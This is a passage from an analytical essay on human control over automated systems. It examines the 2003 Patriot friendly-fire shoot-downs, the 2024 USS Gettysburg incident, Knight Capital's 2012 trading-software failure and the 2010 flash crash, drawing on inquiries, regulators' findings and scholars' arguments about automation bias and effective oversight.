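The result was automation bias, which Hawley says has two effects. Operators stop monitoring properly, and they accept the machine's recommendation without thinking. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that crews with such limited training should not operate a weapon as lethal as Patriot.

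None of this surprised Hawley, who had written a paper in 1992 applying research on automation to air defence and had argued, without success, that the Army should be careful with the automatic mode. In 2004 a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". This is Hawley's own recollection and it flatters him, but the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry independently reached the same view of the training.

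Automation bias doesn't fully explain the Tornado shoot-down. It describes people who ignore evidence against the machine or don't look for it, but the Patriot crew had very little such evidence to find. They checked by sending an IFF interrogation, and the lack of a reply was consistent with the computer's classification. Even a sceptical operator with the same equipment might have fired.

### Two of eleven engagements, or two in 41,000 flights

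Patriot's error rate varies greatly with the denominator used. American batteries fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, and 2 of the targets were allied aircraft, an 18 percent rate that Hawley calls unacceptable. But coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights over a region with 60 Patriot batteries, or one shoot-down for every 20,500 flights. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

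Both figures are correct. The rate per sortie measures a pilot's risk of being shot down by a Patriot, while the rate per engagement is closer to what an operator needs when deciding whether to believe the symbol on the screen. Real targets were so scarce that even a tiny error rate per sortie made friendly aircraft a large share of the engagements. If only one friendly aircraft had been lost in 41,000 sorties, half the actual rate, it would still have been one of ten engagements.

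The 18 percent also leaves out any false alarms that didn't end in a launch. The reporter quoted in the AI Incident Database described operators seeing spurious ballistic missiles on their screens and wondering whether the computer had generated them by mistake. Since nine of the eleven engagements were against real missiles, the crews evidently did not fire at most of the false ones. The operators may have recognised them as false, which would count in their favour, but some may have disappeared from the screen before anyone had to decide whether to fire.

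### Human misjudgement and automation failure

Official statements often blamed one side or the other. Central Command emphasised the Tornado's broken IFF. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. However, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament there was no single cause.

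The Tornado's IFF equipment malfunctioned, but the Patriot computer worked as designed, matching the aircraft's flight path to criteria its programmers had given it. Those criteria were too broad, and people had chosen them years earlier and thousands of miles away. This supports the origin claim, that people's assumptions are built into every machine. But the human origin of the criteria did not help the crew, who could not see how broad they were or narrow them in the minute available. The crew's own misjudgement was to accept the computer's classification, as they had been trained to do.

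If Hawley is right, the false track in the F/A-18 case was an automation failure, because the system reported an object that wasn't there. The battery then worked as designed, since in automatic mode it is meant to fire when a launcher becomes ready and a target is present. The human error was the tactical director's, who gave an order without understanding what it would do. The system made this mistake easy because the order seemed only to prepare the battery but in fact caused it to fire.

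People disagree about how harshly to judge the director. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight, when he supposedly had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the Washington Post that he did not hold the operators responsible.

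### Whether the crews had effective control

Scharre writes that the battery that shot down the Tornado was in a semi-automatic mode that required its crew to approve each engagement, so they could have saved the aircraft by doing nothing. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

But if the symbol had been right and an anti-radiation missile had been coming, waiting could have killed the crew, so they had a deadline even though the system would not fire without their approval. To hold fire sensibly, they needed some reason to doubt the computer. The Mode 1 codes or a fuller picture of the airspace from headquarters might have given them one, but they had neither. They also hadn't been taught that a friendly jet coming in to land could look like a missile.

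The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado therefore failed the test for effective control. They could stop the system but couldn't predict its error or recognise it in time. They lacked information and understanding, which the Army could have supplied, more than they lacked time. The Army has since changed its training so that operators learn to query the system and look for evidence against its classification. The crew lacked control because of how the Army had equipped and prepared them, and another crew with the same machine might have had control.

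The tactical director in the F/A-18 case was in a worse position, even though commanders had just added a safeguard. Under the standby rule, no missile could launch until a person acted, but that person was approving the readiness of a launcher rather than an attack on a particular target. The director had the authority to hold fire and, on Hawley's account, wanted to do so for the moment. He launched a missile anyway because he could not predict what his order would do.

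Once the interceptor was in the air, he could stop it only by ordering an abort. This did not give him effective control, because he would have had to realise that a battery had fired, work out that the supposed ballistic missile did not exist, and give the order before the interceptor reached the area. If Central Command's version is correct instead, he still lacked effective control, because the batteries' reports appeared to confirm one another and he had no reason to try to abort.

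As Mindell observes, people add human approvals when lives are at stake, and commanders added the standby rule within days of the first deaths. But the new approval did not give anyone more control over what the battery would shoot at, and it became the step that set off the second accident.

### Scharre's defence of the human operator

Scharre accepts that the people in the loop failed twice, but he credits them with quickly regaining control of a badly performing system and halting it before it could shoot down many more friendly aircraft. He considers the cause of the F/A-18 loss too unusual to happen again. The conditions behind the Tornado's loss were more common, and Patriot batteries in training had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. If no human had been able to intervene, he argues, the same error could have recurred until the battery ran out of missiles.

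The comparison with an unsupervised Patriot is fair, and it matters for anyone deciding whether to remove the operators, but the word "quickly" is harder to defend. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left the automatic mode in use and changed only the state of the launchers. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a second aircraft. Hawley reports that the Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That order stopped the shoot-downs, but it came from senior officers, not from the crews at the consoles.

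With this order, the military regained control over the harm Patriot could do to its own side but gave up much of the protection it was there to provide. Crews often have too little time to ask for permission before intercepting a ballistic missile, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop.

Scharre's argument therefore holds for the campaign as a whole but not for the individual shots. People could limit how many aircraft Patriot destroyed, a real form of control that a landmine, for example, does not allow. This did not help the three men who died, because the decision that mattered for each of them was over within minutes.

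Hawley would keep the automatic mode because he thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who insisted on approving each shot. He wants expert crews who know from experience when to trust the system and when to check it. He also warns that a Patriot with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is set to. The Army has made some of the changes he wanted, but when he wrote in 2017 it was still moving operators on before they became proficient, and incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in its tests.

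### Whether the problem is peculiar to Patriot

Ingvild Bode, of the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies, and Tom Watts, of the University of Hertfordshire, looked for the same problem in other air-defence systems. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 systems and examines several disasters, including one in 1988 in which the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They argue that decades of small upgrades have left operators with a minimal but very difficult role, and that operators' part in choosing specific targets is now "essentially meaningless".

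To judge a target, an operator must know what is happening in the airspace and how the computer selects and ranks threats. Bode and Watts found that operators do not always know either. Many of the short-range guns and missiles that Bode and Watts catalogued, which protect ships and bases at the last moment, take about six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to firing at it. The researchers doubt that anyone can deliberate in that time.

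They also argue that under such pressure a requirement for human approval can turn into a veto with a time limit. The Tornado case shows why the distinction still matters. If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval doesn't fire, as it would if the operator only had a veto. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and because their battery needed approval, they had a better chance of saving the Tornado than a veto would have given them, but they did not know that they should withhold approval.

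The catalogue relies on open sources such as manufacturers' brochures and press reports, and Bode and Watts describe its entries as indicative rather than definite. It covers what the systems can do, but armies keep many of the rules on how crews may use them secret. A ship's gun that can fire by itself may stay in manual mode most of the time. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that operators would struggle to control these systems in automatic mode than the claim that human control has already become meaningless in ordinary use.

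One of their examples also shows that more technology can improve human control if it helps people check the computer instead of merely speeding it up. The makers of the French Crotale system added an infrared camera that lets the operator see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. The camera gives the operator evidence that does not come from the radar, and the Patriot crews lacked such evidence.

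Bode and Watts worry most about the precedent that existing air defences set for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Diplomats discussing such a treaty have concentrated on future systems and largely left existing air defences aside. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, has suggested that two of these defences, Iron Dome and the Phalanx naval gun, seem to keep meaningful human control, partly because a person can override them. If governments accept that the possibility of an override is enough, a future treaty could allow weapons whose supervisors have no more control than the tactical director had in 2003.

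### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

In a similar mistake two decades after the Patriot accidents, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024 while protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had just attacked the carrier's group with drones and cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the attack came earlier than the crew expected and added to their stress.

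Within about a minute, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at two of the carrier's own Super Hornet fighters, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. One missile destroyed its target as the crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

Navy investigators called the shoot-down preventable. They found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in his combat information centre, the room from which the crew runs the ship's defences, could not help him regain it. Task & Purpose reports that the investigators thought physiological and psychological factors might have impaired the watch team's understanding of what was happening.

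These findings concern people who lost track of the situation, so they are not evidence that the ship's automation overrode anyone. They show that air-defence crews can still fail because they lack an accurate picture, long after the inquiries of 2003 identified that danger. As with Patriot, the firing ended before it caused mass casualties. The third jet survived, and the pilots of the first survived only because they ejected in time.

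## Human monitoring at Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital's trading software sent orders to the stock exchanges by itself while staff watched, so the staff were on the loop. A Patriot battery that needs approval will not fire if its crew does nothing, but Knight's software would keep trading until somebody stopped it. When it went wrong on 1 August 2012, stopping it took about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

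Knight, based in Jersey City, was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares so that others can always trade. It accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The most detailed public account of the accident is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so this is the regulator's version of events.

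### Parent orders, child orders and Power Peg

The fault was in SMARS, a program that routed Knight's orders to the exchanges. SMARS received "parent" orders from the firm's other systems and sent out one or more "child" orders to fill each one. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, for example, SMARS might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. A router like this has to stop sending child orders once the parent order is filled.

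An old feature of SMARS called Power Peg used a counter to add up the shares already traded, and stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still run if activated. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards, so nobody discovered that it would no longer stop when the parent order was filled.

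In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme to attract small investors with better prices. Its programmers wrote new SMARS code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A flag is a yes-or-no setting that determines which code handles an order. Setting it to "yes" started the new function on servers with the new code, but still started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

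SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

None of these changes would have caused damage alone. Moving the counter was harmless as long as nobody used Power Peg, and reusing the flag would have been safe if Power Peg had been removed from every server. Decisions made in 2003, 2005 and 2012 combined to produce the fault, which occurred on a single server.

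### The morning of 1 August

The first warnings came at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Some customers had sent orders under the new scheme for early trading. As SMARS processed them, another of Knight's systems began sending e-mails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees had received 97 of these messages by 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review such messages when they arrived. The wording may also have made the error seem harmless, since Knight had stopped using the Power Peg feature nine years earlier and staff would have expected it to be disabled.

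When the market opened at 9:30, seven of the servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders long after the parent orders were filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as complete, but SMARS did not receive that information.

Senior staff saw almost at once that a large volume of shares was building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily kept several kinds of holdings, including trades that its systems could not match to any unfilled order. Because the account mixed trades from several sources, the staff could not quickly find out why it was growing.

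The head of the New York Stock Exchange said that the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De la Merced reported in the New York Times. A Wall Street Journal article excerpted on Slashdot puts the call at about 9:35. Bloomberg News reported that Knight's traders and their supervisors looked through eight sets of software before they found the one at fault.

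Meanwhile, Knight's technology team was trying to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so they started Power Peg in the old code on those servers as well.

John Allspaw, a web-operations engineer, defends this decision in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). He points out that engineers commonly go back to the last working version when new software misbehaves. Knight's engineers had good reason to suspect the new code because the trouble began on its first day of use. But the old version had been safe only because no orders carried the flag, which they now did.

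According to a New York Times analysis, trading volume on the exchange that morning was 12 percent above the average of the previous seven days in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at six times the usual level, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. Accounts differ on how the trading ended. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that the exchange called Knight several times and then decided to shut the firm off. Knight said only that it had removed the software, in a statement that Finextra's *Knight Capital blames tech glitch for stock market chaos* reproduces.

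### The size and speed of the loss

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, SMARS obtained more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. That was an average of nearly 19,000 executions per customer order. In its press release, the SEC (2013) gives 4 million as the number of orders sent, but in its formal findings it counts 4 million executions and refers only to "millions" of orders.

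Knight was left with two sets of unwanted positions. It had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, which means that it had bought shares it didn't want. It also had a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, where it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back. The average speed follows from these figures, since 45 minutes is 2,700 seconds:

4,000,000 executions ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ 1,500 executions a second

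$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the gross position (long plus short) in the 33 Account, but it had not linked the account to any automatic control that would stop orders. If all the unwanted positions went into that account and grew at the average rate, they would have passed the limit in about 0.8 seconds. By the end, they totaled more than 3,300 times the limit.

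This calculation assumes that the positions grew steadily, which they almost certainly did not. The volume figures suggest that trading started more slowly and peaked about half an hour later, and removing the new code gave Power Peg more servers to run on. But even at a tenth of the average rate, the account would have passed its limit in about eight seconds.

Bloomberg News reported that the exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six of the 140 securities it reviewed, those whose prices had moved by 30 percent or more. According to MoneyWeek's *The reign of the machines*, the SEC refused Knight's request to cancel the rest, under rules that regulators had introduced after the flash crash of 2010. Knight sold the shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount. It first estimated its loss at $440 million, but the final figure was over $460 million. Five days after the accident, a group of investors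 paid $400 million for securities that gave them most of the company.

In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10 percent. Some other traders in those stocks got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### Whether Knight's staff had effective control

No human supervisor could have enforced the $2 million limit, because a person cannot read a number on a screen, recognise that it is too high and act in under a second. But exceeding that limit was not serious harm to a firm of Knight's size. Knight had carried on after losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices. Serious harm in 2012 meant a loss that Knight could not absorb, which took longer to build up.

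*Preventing Crashes*, by Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, puts the loss at $10 million a minute. If it had grown evenly, stopping the router at 9:35, around the time the exchange called, would have limited it to roughly $50 million. That loss would have been severe, but Knight would probably not have needed a rescue. The loss by 9:35 might have been even smaller if the trading started slowly. The staff therefore had several minutes to save the firm, compared with the one minute the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado.

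Knight's staff detected the problem quickly and spent most of those minutes diagnosing it. PMON, the firm's main risk-monitoring tool, was badly suited to the job. It showed positions only after the trades had happened and generated no automatic alerts. It also did not display the limits, so users had to remember them. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and its reports became inaccurate.

Yet the staff could have stopped the loss before finding its cause, by disconnecting SMARS from the market as soon as they saw huge positions that nobody could explain. The time condition would then not have included time for diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident, and that the technology team needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market."

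Traders elsewhere were baffled that nobody had done so. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm until the year before, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that a delay of even a minute or two would have surprised him. Howard Tai, an expert on high-speed trading, said that every firm he had worked for had an automatic kill switch, a control that halts all trading at once. IEEE Spectrum's *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* concluded that Knight's software had no effective kill switch.

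Knight's role as a market maker may explain some of the hesitation to switch off. Fortune (2012) pointed out that other high-speed traders can stop whenever they sense trouble, while market makers have to stay open unless there is a major error. Knight's error clearly qualified. Its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, later objected to kill switches operated by the exchanges because they might halt all of a firm's trading when only one part was faulty. His objection has some merit against a switch for the whole firm, but SMARS generally handled about 1 percent or more of US share trading and Knight as a whole about 10 percent, so disconnecting the router alone might have left most of the business running.

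Knight's staff therefore did not have effective control. They couldn't predict what the software would do, and their most drastic attempt to correct it made the problem worse. Automation bias had little to do with this. The Patriot crew accepted the computer's output, whereas Knight's senior staff saw within minutes that something was badly wrong and had people working on it. They wanted to stop the harm and presumably had the authority to do so, but they lacked usable alerts, a way to trace the trades to their source, and a rule requiring them to disconnect first.

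The accident fits the claim that an automated system's behavior originates with people. People left Power Peg on the servers, moved its counter, reused its flag and failed to update the eighth server, and the effects of those actions were still in the system on the morning it failed. But nobody had intended the orders it sent, and knowing that the fault was human did not help anyone find it.

### The rule that already required an automatic stop

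The SEC had anticipated this kind of accident. In November 2010 it adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, for brokers and dealers that send orders directly to exchanges. Firms had to comply from 14 July 2011, although the SEC postponed some of the requirements until 30 November. The whole rule had been in force for eight months when Knight's software failed.

The rule requires a firm to have controls reasonably designed to do two things automatically:

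- Block orders that would take the firm or a customer over a credit or capital threshold set in advance.
- Block erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders with an unreasonable price or size.

The firm must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

Knight had controls of the second kind in the systems that passed orders to SMARS, but very few between SMARS and the market. Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have exposed 212 orders turning into millions. SMARS did limit how far an order's price could differ from the best price available, but the limit did not cover orders that, like the 212, arrived before the opening for the opening auction. Even if it had, it would not have caught a large number of orders at ordinary prices.

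Knight had no automatic capital threshold for the firm as a whole. One of its trading groups already had an automatic limit that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a set amount. Knight therefore knew how to build such a limit but had not put one on the router.

Before the deadline, Knight's compliance department worked with business and technology staff to assess the firm's controls and concluded that the controls satisfied the rule. But they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. After the $7.5 million loss in 2011, Knight changed the system that had failed and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether another system could flood the market in a different way.

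Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. The SEC did not count a person watching PMON as a control. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised clients to note that the violations included relying on people, rather than automated alerts, to monitor Knight's financial exposure.

### Poor controls or a machine that was too fast

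The SEC blamed Knight. Daniel Hawke, who ran the enforcement unit that investigated the case, believed the firm had failed to ask what would happen if a component of its systems malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. He said brokers must ask these questions about each component.

Others put more weight on speed. INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group* acknowledges that the story begins and ends with human error, but places the accident between "fast and faulty computers, and slower humans trying to catch up". Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), who study how people and automated systems work together, use Knight in *Flying by the seat of their pants* to show that Bainbridge's ironies of automation apply to high-speed trading. They write that by the time anyone had spotted the error and withdrawn the software, it was far too late for the firm to recover.

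Baxter and Cartlidge's account combines two events that were many minutes apart. The error was spotted quickly, but withdrawing the software took most of an hour. They wrote before the SEC published its findings, and they favoured the theory that Knight had accidentally released a program for testing its new software, which gave the traders no sign that anything was wrong. The SEC's evidence about Power Peg has since displaced that theory. The SEC also found that senior staff saw the positions at the opening, which contradicts the idea that nobody at Knight knew.

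A better version of the argument from speed comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" holds that some technologies will fail disastrously however well people run them. The parts of these technologies interact in ways nobody expects, and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before people can step in. Perrow's opponents study organisations such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work for years with few accidents, and conclude that good management can prevent disasters. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, draw on both schools. They think automated markets have the features Perrow described, but that better practices inside trading firms could help avoid collapses like Knight's.

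Knight matches the first of Perrow's features well. It would have taken remarkable foresight in 2005 to realise that moving a counter would matter when somebody reused a flag seven years later. Knight matches the second less well, because its staff had time to step in. A limit on the firm's total position would also have stopped the orders whatever had caused them, so nobody would have needed to foresee the problem with Power Peg.

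Allspaw also objects that the SEC compared what Knight did with what the rules required, which doesn't explain why capable people acted as they did. Anyone who knows the outcome can pick out the 97 e-mails, but engineers everywhere receive automated messages that they treat as noise. He also thinks that a standard such as "reasonably designed" invites circular judgements, because a control looks reasonable until it fails.

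One reader of Kitchen Soap replied that hindsight had nothing to do with it. He wrote that order routers were "like little nuclear bombs" and that the SEC had demanded independent limits on them years in advance. Allspaw answered that the rule left firms to decide what an "appropriate" threshold was, and that ten firms would give ten different answers.

Allspaw is persuasive about the e-mails and the missed server. A second technician might have caught the mistake, as the SEC suggests, but might also have missed it. Allspaw's argument is weaker on the capital threshold. The rule let the firm choose the threshold, but it clearly required orders to stop once the firm exceeded it, and Knight had no control that did this for the firm as a whole. That gap was visible even without knowing what happened on 1 August.

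The SEC therefore has the better case on why the firm nearly failed, since Knight could have stopped the router in time with equipment and instructions available in 2012. Those who stress speed are right that people could not have held the position anywhere near $2 million, and the SEC's own rule reflects this by requiring firms to block excessive orders automatically. Even a perfectly prepared team could only have kept the damage to an amount the firm could survive, and would have needed a machine to enforce the limit.

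## Markets with no single supervisor in the flash crash of 2010

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already lower on the day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Thousands of programs and people were reacting to one another, and most of the programs were doing what their owners wanted. The official inquiry did not trace the fall to a malfunction like Knight Capital's two years later, and there was no equivalent of the one faulty router that Knight's staff could have disconnected.

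The SEC investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), reconstructs the afternoon, in places second by second. The agencies' staff concluded that buyers became scarce twice, first in a futures contract and then in individual shares.

### Order books, liquidity and fast traders

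The crash started in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, which came to about $55,000 that day. Buyers and sellers settle in cash, so a buyer gains when the index rises and loses when it falls. An investor who owns billions of dollars in shares and fears a fall can sell E-Minis as insurance, which is quicker than selling the shares.

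The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where all E-Mini trading takes place, keeps an order book, a computerised list of the standing offers to buy and sell at each price. Its computer matches each new order with the best price available. Suppose the book holds offers to buy 100 contracts each at 1,000.00, 999.75 and 999.50. A trader who sells 300 contracts at once uses up all three offers and moves the price by half a point. If the next offer below 1,000.00 were at 990, the same sale would move the price by ten points.

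Traders call a market liquid when they can buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much. Liquidity depends on the offers waiting in the order book. Volume, the number of contracts that change hands, can be high even when liquidity is low. Two traders who sell one contract back and forth a hundred times add a hundred to the volume, although neither wants to keep the contract.

Market makers supply much of the liquidity while holding very little. High-frequency traders do something similar with faster computers and far more trades. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used the exchange's confidential records to sort the 15,422 accounts that traded the E-Mini that day. They classed 16 as high-frequency traders and 179 as market makers. In the three days before the crash, those 16 accounts made up about a third of trading volume, yet their combined holding rarely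 exceeded 4,000 contracts.

### How the selling fed on itself

Investors were already nervous on 6 May because of the debt crisis in Greece. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down about 2.5 percent. The value of standing offers to buy E-Minis had also fallen, from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a further fall. The regulators did not name the company, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that quotes the New York Times at length, adds that Barclays Capital supplied the selling program and that Waddell & Reed chose its settings. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price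 or time.

The company had made a sale of this size before, combining manual trading with several programs that traded based on price and time as well as volume. On that occasion, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the company sold the same number in 20 minutes.

Linking sales to volume is a reasonable way to avoid disturbing a market, as long as high volume means that many people want to buy. It goes wrong when traders are mostly reselling to one another. Suppose that investors who want to keep their contracts buy a steady 900 a minute from the program, and that volume doubles every minute only because fast traders resell contracts to one another.

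| Minute | Volume in the previous minute | Program sells (9%) | Lasting buyers take | Total left with fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 900 | 900 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3,600 | 900 | 3,600 |

After three minutes, fast traders hold 3,600 contracts that they don't want. When they try to sell them, trading volume rises again and the program sells even more. The program has quadrupled its rate of selling, although demand for E-Minis has not increased.

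High-frequency traders bought many of the selling program's early contracts, accumulating a combined holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts overall, a third of the total volume. The program sold faster as volume rose, and the price fell about 3 percent in four minutes.

In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The CFTC and SEC called this a "hot-potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in those seconds, and the standing offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

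### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer stopped all E-Mini trading for five seconds, without anyone at the exchange having to decide. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains the rule behind the pause. Stop-loss orders are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. If the latest price would trigger a series of these orders and push the E-Mini beyond a fixed range of 6 index points, the computer halts trading before carrying them out.

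The price had fallen 5.1 percent since 2:32. When trading resumed, it steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4 percent.

The pause may not have caused the recovery, because the price had fallen so far that bargain hunters might have bought anyway. But the mutual fund company kept selling while the price rose, so the recovery cannot have happened because it stopped. Its program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in roughly six minutes after it, which was more than twice as fast.

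More buyers came in during the recovery. Kirilenko and colleagues studied "fundamental traders", who mostly bought or mostly sold over the day. During the fall, the sellers in this group sold about 84,000 more contracts than they bought, while the buyers' net purchases were only about 50,000. During the recovery, net sales and net purchases were each about 110,000. The recovery began within seconds of the pause, so the pause probably helped buyers return.

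### Shares at one cent and at $100,000

The fall spread to shares through arbitrage, which means buying something where its price is lower and selling its equivalent where the price is higher. As the E-Mini fell, arbitrageurs bought it and sold the shares in the index, or a fund that tracks them. This channel may have been large. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, fundamental buyers failed to absorb roughly 34,000 contracts during the fall, and about 31,000 of these went to "opportunistic" traders, a group that includes arbitrageurs. Any of them who sold shares to offset a purchase moved the selling pressure into the share market.

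Buyers of individual shares became scarce at about 2:45, as the E-Mini was reaching its lowest point. More than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 still sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at least 60 percent away from that price. Some shares sold for one cent, and others for $100,000.

These prices came from stub quotes. Market makers had to display buying and selling prices at all times, even when they had in practice stopped trading, so they posted prices so absurd that they expected nobody to accept them. An order to sell at the best available price normally never reaches a stub quote. But once every serious offer to buy had gone, the best available price was one cent, and the exchanges' computers completed the trade.

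Stop-loss orders exposed ordinary investors to this danger. Suppose an investor owned a share trading at $40 at 2:40 and had left an instruction to sell if it fell to $36. When it did, the instruction became an order to sell at any price, and the next buyer might have been offering $17. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 level. The sale at $17 would have stood because it was just above the $16 cutoff. The investor would have lost $23 on a share that was probably worth about $40 again by 3:00.

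### When programs handed decisions back to people

Buyers withdrew partly because safety features worked as intended. Many firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved beyond a chosen threshold, so that traders and risk managers could assess the market before trading resumed. On 6 May many of these programs paused at about the same time, and people had to decide whether to return to the market.

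The firms had good reasons to hesitate. The prices on their screens might have been wrong, and some were certainly late. According to ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010), the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities ran 5 to 20 seconds or more behind for over five minutes, starting at 2:44. The firms also worried about their losses and whether their systems could handle so many orders. Because prices were falling in so many kinds of securities at once, some people feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about.

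Firms also worried that the exchanges would cancel trades afterwards. A firm might buy a share for $10 on one exchange and sell it for $30 on another, for an apparent profit of $20. If the exchange later cancelled only the purchase, the firm would have sold a share it didn't own and would have to buy one at the recovered price of, say, $40. During the crash, nobody could know which trades would stand, because the exchanges had not yet chosen the 60 percent threshold for cancelling trades.

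Some firms offered to buy fewer shares or offered worse prices, and a significant number left the market altogether. Others traded by hand, but because volume had risen almost tenfold, they could follow only some of their usual shares. Firms that normally bought small investors' shares themselves now sent most of those orders to the exchanges, where the orders competed for the few buyers left.

Handing the decisions back to people therefore probably deepened the shortage. While a firm checked its data, its offers were missing from the book, but the market stayed open and sell orders kept arriving. The offers came back only when somebody decided to return. The E-Mini pause avoided this problem because it stopped buyers and sellers together, so nobody could sell into an empty book, and it ended automatically.

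But the programs had paused before anyone made a decision, so people did not cause those offers to disappear at first. Leaving the programs on might have kept more buyers in the market, but it might also have ruined a firm whose program was trading on false prices. People also helped end the shortage, and by about 3:00, after firms had checked their data and systems, most prices were back to normal. The CFTC and SEC learned about these decisions from interviews with large firms, which had an interest in presenting their withdrawal as prudent. The trades at one cent confirm that buyers had gone, but they don't show how much of the delay was necessary.

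Nothing required the firms to offer realistic prices. WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* argued that no one would step in to save a crashing market. A stronger duty to trade might not solve this, because market makers can interpret a duty narrowly, as the stub quotes showed. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity* (2026) examines whether electronic market makers with a formal mandate keep to it when a share plunges, stop trading, or join in the selling. It cites Cespa and Vives (2025), who found that firms may join a sell-off when the market lacks transparency, because they fear the sellers know something they don't.

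### The dispute over causes

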